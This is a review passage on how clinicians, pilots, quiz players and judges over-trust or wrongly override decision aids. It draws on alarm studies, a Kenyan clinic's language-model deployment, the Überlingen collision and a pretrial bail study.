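When people comply less with alarms after false ones, researchers call it the cry-wolf effect. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in a simulation where 68 people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. According to Yamani, who worked on the study, the aid was either always right or right 70 percent of the time, and some versions were prone to false alarms and others to misses. People complied less with the aid that gave false alarms and relied less on the one that missed problems.

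Jackson and colleagues found that false alarms and misses reduced trust about equally. An earlier thesis, *Type of automation failure* (2004), found that false alarms reduced trust more. The results may differ because Jackson and colleagues made both errors equally noticeable, whereas a false alarm normally attracts attention and a miss may not. Yamani reports that changes in trust helped explain the effect of errors on compliance, but not their effect on reliance.

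Compliance can fall even when people still respond to most true alarms. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose system was prone to false alarms responded to about 67 percent of its alarms, compared with 96 percent for the perfect system. But they still responded to 93 percent of the true alarms. Most of the drop came from false alarms that they correctly rejected after looking at the gauge.

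Wickens and Colcombe found that more false alarms could improve performance. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses among 80 aircraft, and in another, 16 false alarms and 4 misses. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they identified collision courses more accurately and tracked better. The researchers had predicted that a slower response might improve accuracy, because a collision becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer.

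Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, found no cry-wolf effect. Sixty students earned points by operating a simulated drill, and an alarm told them when to check whether a cart was full. The alarm's false-alarm rate ranged from 3 to 15 percent across groups, but every group responded to about 97 percent of alarms. The drill earned 3 points a second and a full cart was worth 100. Checking only required switching briefly to another window, so students lost very few points when an alarm was false. The researchers think this is why false alarms did not discourage people from responding. Students in Meyer's 2001 study also kept responding to warnings that carried no useful information, although they partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were.

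How easily people can check an alarm may therefore explain much of the disagreement. People who can check easily have little reason to ignore an alarm, even if it is often false, but a busy doctor who would have to interrupt a consultation has more. The effect may also be larger in practice than in the experiments, because the alarms in the experiments were right fairly often. When it sounded, the false-alarm-prone alarm used by Dixon and colleagues was right 56 percent of the time, and the one used by Wickens and Colcombe 72 percent, compared with 16 percent in the disease example.

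An unreliable device can also make people use a reliable one less. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), people monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable.

### Medication alerts

Prescribing software shows each doctor many kinds of alert, so she might learn from useless alerts of one kind to dismiss useful alerts of another. Clinicians call this habit alert fatigue. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in American outpatient care and found that prescribers overrode 53 percent of them. Reviewers judged only 53 percent of a sample of these overrides appropriate.

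The averages obscure a large difference between types of alert. Prescribers overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of alerts about poor kidney function, which can require a different drug or dose. Reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney overrides. If the samples were representative, prescribers wrongly rejected about 6 percent of all allergy alerts and 69 percent of all kidney alerts.

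A doctor can be right to override an alert that is factually correct. For example, a patient may have a recorded allergy to a drug but have taken it since without a reaction. The alert correctly reports the recorded allergy but gives the doctor no reason to change the prescription.

### Penda Health's first AI Consult

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, offers unusually detailed evidence on language-model advice in ordinary care. Clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship, treat most of its patients. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic medical records. When a clinician clicked a button, OpenAI's GPT-4o commented on her notes and suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments.

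Clinicians had to ask this first version for advice, so it was not an alarm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The advice fitted local guidelines in 99 percent of visits, though 8 percent of responses contained something potentially harmful. In 62 percent of visits, clinicians still made no changes in response to the advice.

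Many of those visits needed no change, because the reviewers found safety concerns in only 547 of the clinicians' original notes. But in 362 visits, the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given helpful guidance. In only 118 visits, the clinician removed or reduced the risk after seeing the advice.

Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians adopted 22 percent of the beneficial advice and 58 percent of the harmful advice (67 of 115 cases). This comparison probably makes the clinicians look worse at telling good advice from bad than they were. When the researchers re-examined the advice rated as a major safety concern, they found that much of it was a matter of judgement. Most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by keeping her plan, but she had to change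 her plan to adopt beneficial advice. The figures therefore fit the simpler explanation that clinicians tended to stick with their original plans.

Some of the model's mistakes were obvious to anyone working in the clinics. It read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95 percent as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Agweyu and colleagues argue that clinicians lost confidence in the tool because of responses like these, and so ignored much of its good advice.

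*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 42 staff, who complained that the model recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya, suggested tests that their clinics rarely did, and departed from national protocols, for example on fluids for dehydration. Four said that it misidentified medicines, and one said that it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Clinicians who know the national protocol well can spot such errors at once, and obvious errors damage trust most.

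But the interviews only partly support the claim that these errors led clinicians to ignore good advice. Obong'o and colleagues found that confidence in the tool grew overall, as training and support from colleagues overcame early scepticism. Clinicians used it in 4 percent of visits at first and 47 percent eight months later, and 99.5 percent of their ratings were positive. The interviews did not test whether clinicians who had seen an ill-fitting answer then rejected more good ones. They also showed that some clinicians did not consult the tool because a case seemed familiar.

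### Penda's red alerts

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a system that checked the notes automatically. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they did not have to change their decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians who could see these alerts with clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. The study covered 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded it and took part in the analysis. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the software's last check still found a serious problem. At first, this share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so showing the alerts made almost no difference.

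Clinicians may have ignored alerts for reasons other than distrust. The software was often slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the alert came too late. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share left in red then fell to 20 percent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40 percent among those who did not. Penda made these changes at around the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. During this later period, independent physicians found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the visits of clinicians who saw the alerts.

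The red alerts avoided the base-rate problem of the disease example because treatment errors were common. The published results imply that clinicians without the aid made treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits, by the reviewing physicians' standard, so even a crude alarm would often be right. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the last treatment check was red and 34 percent where it was green. For the choice of tests, however, red alerts did not predict errors.

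Korom and colleagues also describe the death of an infant who had come in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software had produced several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. The death happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, so the record does not show whether the clinician ignored correct alerts or never saw them.

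A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

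Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed at least some of it. In most of these, the clinician probably accepted some good advice but left out something important. A simple count of alerts followed and ignored would miss these omission errors.

Even so, the clinicians with the aid wrote more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans than those without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the aid, but the result was compatible with no effect. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

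### The Überlingen collision

People can also reject a correct alarm because another person tells them to do the opposite. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft have it, the systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

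According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, an air traffic controller noticed late that a Tupolev and a Boeing were on course to collide, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but another crew member replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. Both aircraft kept descending, the Boeing because its pilots were following TCAS, and they collided about half a minute after the TCAS instructions.

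The Tupolev's crew made an omission error, but the report gives no reason to attribute it to a history of false alarms. They had only seconds to choose between two conflicting instructions, one of them from a controller, whom pilots normally obey. The investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. They had already recommended in October 2002 that pilots be required to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

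## How much accuracy is lost when good advice is rejected

To measure how much accuracy people lose by rejecting good advice, researchers compare the accuracy of people alone, the aid alone, and people with the aid. They compare these with the accuracy people would reach if they followed every correct recommendation and otherwise kept their own first answers. This last figure is a ceiling, because nobody can tell good advice from bad that well.

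Comparing people's accuracy with that of the aid alone matters most here, because people who do worse than their aid must have made more omission errors than correct overrides.

### The evidence before current models

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall came from the experiments in which the AI alone beat the people. Where the people alone beat the AI, the combination tended to do better than either.

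One would expect that pattern if people override aids at a similar rate regardless of quality. Overrides often correct a mistake when the aid is weak but usually introduce one when it is strong.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's. More recent reviews of medical studies find a similar pattern. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 clinical studies published up to October 2025. Of the 87 that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 reported a benefit, though the measures ranged from accuracy to time saved. It also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which clinicians with AI seldom did better than both the AI alone and clinicians alone.

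Many studies cannot show how much accuracy is lost when good advice is rejected, because they don't report how accurate the aid is on its own. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, Strong and colleagues found that only 36 also reported the accuracy of the AI alone. In the other 31, a rise in clinicians' accuracy from 70 to 75 percent would look like a success even if the AI alone was right 95 percent of the time.

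### Barrett's oesophagus

In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the lower gullet changes in a way that can lead to cancer. Endoscopists inspect it for early growths, which are easy to miss. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of the condition with and without an aid that highlighted suspicious areas. Their counts for 1,034 pairs of diagnoses give all four figures.

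| | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists alone | 710 | 68.7% |
| Endoscopists with the aid | 770 | 74.5% |
| Aid alone | 880 | 85.1% |
| Following only the correct advice | 950 | 91.9% |

The aid improved the endoscopists' accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but they would have gained more than 16 if they had always followed it. In 165 cases, they reached a wrong diagnosis although the aid was right. These cases make up 16 percent of all decisions, as the study reports, and 19 percent of those in which the aid was right.

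Always following the aid would have gained the 165 diagnoses that only the aid got right and lost the 55 that only the endoscopists got right, for a net improvement of 110 diagnoses, or just under 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues suggest it would have produced about 16 percent more correct diagnoses, which overstates the benefit because it leaves out the 55 losses.

Of the 165 errors, 154 were ones the endoscopists had also made without the aid. They had made 240 wrong diagnoses without it that it could have corrected, and they corrected 86 of them after seeing its answer. In the other 11 cases, the endoscopists were right without the aid and wrong with it, although the aid was right too. The researchers attribute these 11 errors to algorithm aversion, but it is at least as likely that the endoscopists judged the same video differently on another viewing.

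The endoscopists seemed to find the aid fairly trustworthy. The 16 who completed a survey rated their trust in its predictions at 3.8 out of 5 for harmless tissue and 3.4 for growths. In interviews, they often could not explain why they had disregarded a recommendation, except to say that it "did not feel right".

Experience made little difference to how often participants rejected correct advice. The four experts and the 18 non-experts both reached a wrong diagnosis in 19 percent of the cases where the aid was right. In the ear study by Yi and colleagues, however, professors rejected the aid's answer in 34 percent of the cases where it contradicted their first diagnosis, compared with 16 percent for senior residents and 20 percent for junior residents. The professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

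### Skin lesions

Dermatologists may be even harder to persuade. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions and varied whether the AI's advice was correct. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed public data from dermatology and four other datasets. The dermatology participants corrected only about 10 percent of their initial errors when the AI was right, and kept about 85 percent of their right answers when it was wrong.

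People who change their minds this rarely gain almost nothing from a good aid, even though the second figure sounds reassuring. The invented doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases, and her aid is right in 90. The aid can correct her in 27 cases and mislead her in 7. At the dermatology rates, she would gain about three right answers and lose one, finishing at 72 percent, compared with 90 percent if she had copied the aid.

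### Open-ended diagnosis and treatment

The cases so far had a short list of possible answers, but a language model can also help with the more open-ended work of deciding what might be wrong with a patient and what to do about it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 92 percent.

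Rejected advice can explain only part of that 16-point gap. The physicians had access to a chatbot but may not have seen its best answer. If they didn't ask it the right question, they received no good advice to reject.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by showing physicians a complete recommendation. They used a language model to generate patient scenarios from a clinical reference work, and nine primary care physicians split 200 of them. For each scenario, the physician wrote a plan, saw a Google model's recommendation, and could then revise the plan. A second model graded the plans against the reference work.

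The physicians' plans fully met the standard in 50.5 percent of scenarios before they saw the advice and 70.0 percent afterwards. The AI's plans met it in 81.5 percent. The physicians gained about five-eighths of what they would have gained by submitting the AI's plan unchanged. They gained most on cases that normally go to a specialist, where their score rose from 30 to 60 percent. They left their plan unchanged in 8 percent of these cases, compared with 22 percent of routine clinic cases.

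Advice rarely made a plan worse. Scores rose in 51 scenarios and fell in 6.

The remaining gap of 11.5 points is harder to interpret than the one in the Barrett's study. A physician can accept one part of a suggested treatment plan, such as a blood test, and reject another, such as a referral, so the study has no single count of correct advice rejected. The grading also penalised a missing step more heavily than an unnecessary one. A physician who sensibly left out a test of little value could lose marks, while the AI could list every test without losing any. In one case, the AI suggested starting thyroid medication before a confirmatory test, and the physician rightly refused.

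The measured gain may also be larger than the advice's real effect, because no control group revised its plans without advice. Some physicians might have noticed their own omissions on a second look.

The AI in this study was already behind newer versions when the results came out. On a larger set of 3,200 scenarios, it met the standard 79.7 percent of the time, and a later model in the same series reached 84.6 percent with the same method. As aids improve, physicians who accept the same share of advice will do better, but each rejection is more likely to be a mistake.

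### An aid that was worse than the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors who treat it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an aid for these decisions with 228 American critical care physicians. They chose difficult cases, and five sepsis experts scored every possible treatment in advance.

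Without AI, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56.3 percent of the time, although the difference could be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have lowered their rate by more than 24 percentage points, to 31.8 percent.

Physicians who saw the AI's advice chose the exact treatment it recommended 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for unaided physicians. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, so they did not perform this well by identifying and rejecting the bad advice. But when the recommendation was poor, they were more inclined to choose a treatment one step away from it, with a little more or less fluid or medication. These neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than ones further away.

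A simple count of advice followed and rejected would miss cases where rejected advice still helped. A physician who adjusts a poor recommendation into a good treatment has overridden it, but it may still have helped her. A few participants wrote that the advice made them reconsider the case, and one "felt like someone else was watching over me".

Two other ways of presenting the advice worked less well. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose an optimal treatment 47.9 percent of the time, and those who saw options to avoid chose one 42.9 percent of the time. The researchers had expected these formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more room to think.

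Using the hospital records of 6,928 past patients, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated that the same aid's recommendations would have led to better outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. The estimated advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal signs in several organs and for those whose reasonable treatment options differed widely. A hospital that saw only the overall result might have urged doctors to agree with the aid more often, including in cases where this would do harm.

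### Why 3.9 percent and 16 percent are not comparable

Some teams reject very little good advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. On 1,440 questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

The players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, an AI picked at random 59.4 percent, and the final answers 81.7 percent. The final score is slightly higher than teams would have reached by choosing the right answer whenever the players or either AI had it, because teams sometimes worked out a new answer from the AIs' suggestions.

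Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances for help and were misled 1.7 percent of the time. The first percentage covers only questions where the team started out wrong and at least one AI gave the right answer. The second covers questions where the team started out right and, under the formal definition, at least one AI was wrong. The published accuracies imply roughly 550 questions in the first group and at most about 620 in the second, so teams missed around 22 chances and were misled no more than about 10 times.

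The 16 percent in the Barrett's study is a share of all decisions. Measured the same way, the quiz teams' missed chances come to about 1.5 percent. The quiz study uses a share of the chances for help instead, and by that measure the endoscopists missed 154 of 240, or 64 percent. The endoscopists rejected far more good advice by either measure, at about 10 times the quiz teams' rate by the first and 16 times by the second.

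The quiz players probably did better because they often knew when they did not know the answer. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or little confidence in their own, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96 percent of the time. An endoscopist looking at a video, by contrast, nearly always has an opinion to defend. The organisers had also written the questions so that people and AIs would be good at different ones.

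Even these players failed to switch 64.5 percent of the time when one AI shared their wrong answer and the other had the right one. Such cases must have been rare, since teams missed only about 22 chances in total.

In another part of the game, the AIs could answer on their own unless a team muted them, which meant rejecting all of an AI's future answers without seeing them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs unmuted. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and lost correct answers that its AIs would have given.

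### Which error costs more

The best-known results on the opposite error, following wrong advice, come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while they saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 percent and very experienced ones 46 percent.

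Wrong advice was clearly dangerous for these radiologists, but how much accuracy they would lose to it in practice depends on how often they receive it. The same is true of the clinicians in the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues, who behaved much like the endoscopists but had a far less reliable aid.

| | Clinicians with vignettes | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's reliability | 48% | 85% |
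| Wrong decisions when the aid was right | 16% | 19% |
| Wrong decisions when the aid was wrong | 50% | 64% |
| Omission errors per 100 decisions | 8 | 16 |
| Commission errors per 100 decisions | 26 | 10 |

Both groups handled correct advice much better than wrong advice. But the endoscopists received so much more correct advice that most of their errors came from rejecting it.

If $r$ is the share of correct recommendations that end in a wrong decision, and $w$ is the share of wrong recommendations that do, then omission errors outnumber commission errors whenever the aid's reliability $p$ satisfies

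$$p>\frac{w}{r+w}$$

The dividing line is 75 percent for the clinicians and 77 percent for the endoscopists. In the mammogram study, it is about 80 percent for the two less experienced groups of radiologists and 75 percent for the most experienced group. If the inexperienced radiologists treated advice the same way when the aid was right 95 percent of the time, they would make about 19 omission errors and 4 commission errors per 100 mammograms.

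These lines are only a rough guide, because people may follow a better aid more often, and its rare mistakes may be harder to spot. Liu also describes a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice suddenly dropped. The players' performance fell sharply and only partly recovered, so habits that suit a reliable aid can be harmful once it becomes unreliable.

Counting errors also does not show how many of them the advice caused. When the aid was wrong, the endoscopists made 99 wrong diagnoses, but they had also got 79 of those cases wrong without it. In the other 20, they abandoned a right diagnosis after wrong advice. They kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice 154 times, nearly eight times as often.

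The effect of always agreeing with an aid shows more directly whether people should follow it more. Always agreeing would have raised the endoscopists' accuracy by 11 percentage points, but it would have lowered the vignette clinicians' score from 66 to 48 percent and hurt the sepsis physicians' performance even more.

General scepticism is a poor way to avoid losing accuracy by following bad advice. In an experiment on judging art, Liu found that people who did better when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct.

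### From vignettes to patients

Nearly all of these figures come from studies in which people judge recorded or invented cases, and several features of these studies affect the size of the losses. Researchers often plant wrong advice to have enough of it to study, which makes the aid look less reliable than a real one. Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

The mix of cases is usually artificial too. More than half of the Barrett's videos showed a growth, far more than an endoscopist would see in routine check-ups. With fewer growths, a larger share of the aid's warnings would be false, and its reliability and the balance of errors could change. The accuracy figures also give a missed cancer and a needless biopsy equal weight.

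A wrong answer in a vignette is final, but in practice a doctor can order another test or see the patient again, and a pharmacist may catch a dangerous prescription. Some omission errors would therefore do no harm, though others would delay urgent treatment. Vignettes also give the doctor and the aid the same written facts. In a real consultation, the doctor may have noticed something that the aid has no record of, so some of her overrides would be better than they look in an experiment.

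Studies of actual treatment seldom show how much is lost when good advice is rejected. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions that Strong and colleagues found, only four judged the results by what happened to patients. Decisions that are rated better do not always lead to measurably better health. In the Penda Health trial, for example, treatment plans improved but the effect on treatment failure remained uncertain.

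Single-session studies also cannot show how an aid changes its users. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, in which doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Something else may have caused the decline, since the study only compared the periods before and after. But if people's unaided accuracy falls over time, an aid could appear more and more helpful without making the final decisions any better.

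The strongest evidence from patients comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It measured the combined effect of good and bad advice, and detection can rise in such a trial even if radiologists reject many correct warnings.

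## When overriding the aid is justified

A person may have good reasons to reject advice that looks correct. She may have information that the aid lacks, have a goal that it doesn't account for, or notice that it is using wrong information.

Economists call what a person knows and the aid doesn't private information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, explains how such information can help or mislead a judge. A risk score uses only recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo, but she may be swayed by things that predict little, such as a defendant's manner or her own tiredness.

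Private information has to be fairly strong to justify an override. Suppose an aid puts the risk that a defendant will miss court at 15 percent, and a judge detains people only above 40 percent. To justify detention, a new fact must raise the odds from 15:85 to 40:60. It would have to be almost four times as common among people who miss court as among those who attend, even after allowing for everything the aid already uses, and few facts about a stranger are that informative.

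Overriding an aid can be justified even when the person accepts its predictions, if the recommendation serves the wrong goal. When an aid recommends the treatment with the best chance of survival, but the patient would rather have a shorter life at home than a longer one in hospital, a doctor who rejects the advice has not made a mistake. But someone who made a poor prediction can always claim afterwards that she was pursuing another goal, so it is important to settle the goal before judging the override.

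The information entered into an aid can also be wrong. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in American pretrial systems, many of them officers who calculate risk scores for judges. One said that the rule counting defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week left room for argument about informal jobs. Some officers suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined an interview, which left those defendants without a score. But officers also admitted to adjusting inputs because they disliked the result, so human discretion can introduce errors as well as correct them.

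### The outcomes nobody sees

To find out whether overrides help, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without them. Suppose an aid recommends releasing ten defendants and a judge detains them all. Her overrides were all correct if all ten would have fled, and all mistaken if all ten would have come to court. The court's records would be the same either way, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court.

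Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it also affects the aids, because earlier bail decisions hide some of the outcomes that a risk score is supposed to predict.

One solution is to compare strict judges with lenient ones. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did this with a method called contraction. If a court assigns cases almost at random, a judge who releases 90 percent of defendants and one who releases 80 percent see similar people. Researchers can start with the defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and have an algorithm choose the riskiest to hypothetically detain until only 80 percent of her original caseload remains free. They can then compare this group's misconduct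 with that of the defendants the strict judge released. In these comparisons, algorithms did better than some judges.

### The bail study

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses differences in leniency to study overrides directly. It examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same main findings.

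Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of the total, and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. They generally decided from the report alone, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes.

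A judge may override the algorithm only because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate strictness from skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. They defined misconduct as missing court or being arrested again before the case ended.

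The researchers still needed to know how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The city assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, and the judges' release rates ranged from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the defendants that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. They estimated that 14.7 percent of defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. They then repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score. For those the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8 percent.

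The result depends heavily on the method. If the researchers had ignored the random assignment and considered only the extremes in which all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

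The comparison with chance is less secure than the comparison with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points, and it depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct, so the estimate implies that only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have done so. The detained defendants would then have been safer on average than the released ones, although about two in five of them had the algorithm's highest score for a new arrest. This is surprising but possible, and an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 percent estimate would shift the 9 percent figure by about six points.

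The main finding held up better when the researchers varied their method. In one check, they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each risk score and assumed the worst case for the algorithm beyond that. Even then, at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

### What sets the better judges apart

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck does not seem to explain this, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases helped predict her performance in the second half.

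Because individual judges' results were uncertain, Angelova and colleagues labelled judges "low-skill" if there was at least a 90 percent chance that they did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. Some "high-skill" judges may therefore be no better than the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm used. Experience, sex, race and political affiliation did not reliably distinguish the groups, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

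Private information seems to be the main difference between high-skill and low-skill judges. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. A judge should do better than this model if she departs from her usual pattern because she noticed something useful, and worse if she departs from it because of irrelevant details. High-skill judges did better than their model, and low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

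Low-skill judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave less weight to pretrial officers' warnings, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. After low-skill judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

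High-skill judges may have prevented some misconduct as well as predicting it. They were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions, and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If these conditions prevented some misconduct, the judges would look like better forecasters than they were, but their overrides would still have been useful because of the conditions.

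### Is misconduct the right measure?

One objection to the study is that bail decisions involve more than predicting misconduct. Detention can make a person lose her job or separate her from her children, so a humane judge might release a single mother and detain someone with a slightly lower risk and fewer responsibilities. The defendants this judge released would have a higher misconduct rate than those the algorithm released, even if she predicted risk perfectly.

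Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city lets judges consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct, and that the court tells judges this explicitly. They also assume nothing about how many people judges should release, so their comparison does not count leniency against a judge.

They then looked for signs that judges were pursuing other goals:

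- If judges cared mainly about violent crime, they should do better when only violent arrests count. The results were similar, and when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.
- If judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness, the less accurate ones should be fairer. About a third of judges did produce smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, among defendants equally likely to misbehave, but the more accurate judges tended to be the fairer ones.
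- If judges favoured some kinds of defendant, they should do better when compared with the algorithm within each group. At least 74 percent did worse within every group, whether the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge.

These checks make it unlikely that other goals explain most of the gap, but they cannot rule out a preference based on something that varies within the groups, such as whether a defendant has children. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges did have such goals, the study would show that they failed at their legal task, but not that they predicted badly. By the legal standard, the judges would still have been wrong to reject correct advice.

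This reply works only where the law sets a single, measurable goal. In sentencing, judges may also consider deterrence and retribution, so a sentence that departs from a risk score is not necessarily a mistake. The researchers say their method is hard to apply to sentencing.

### Managers who hire against a test

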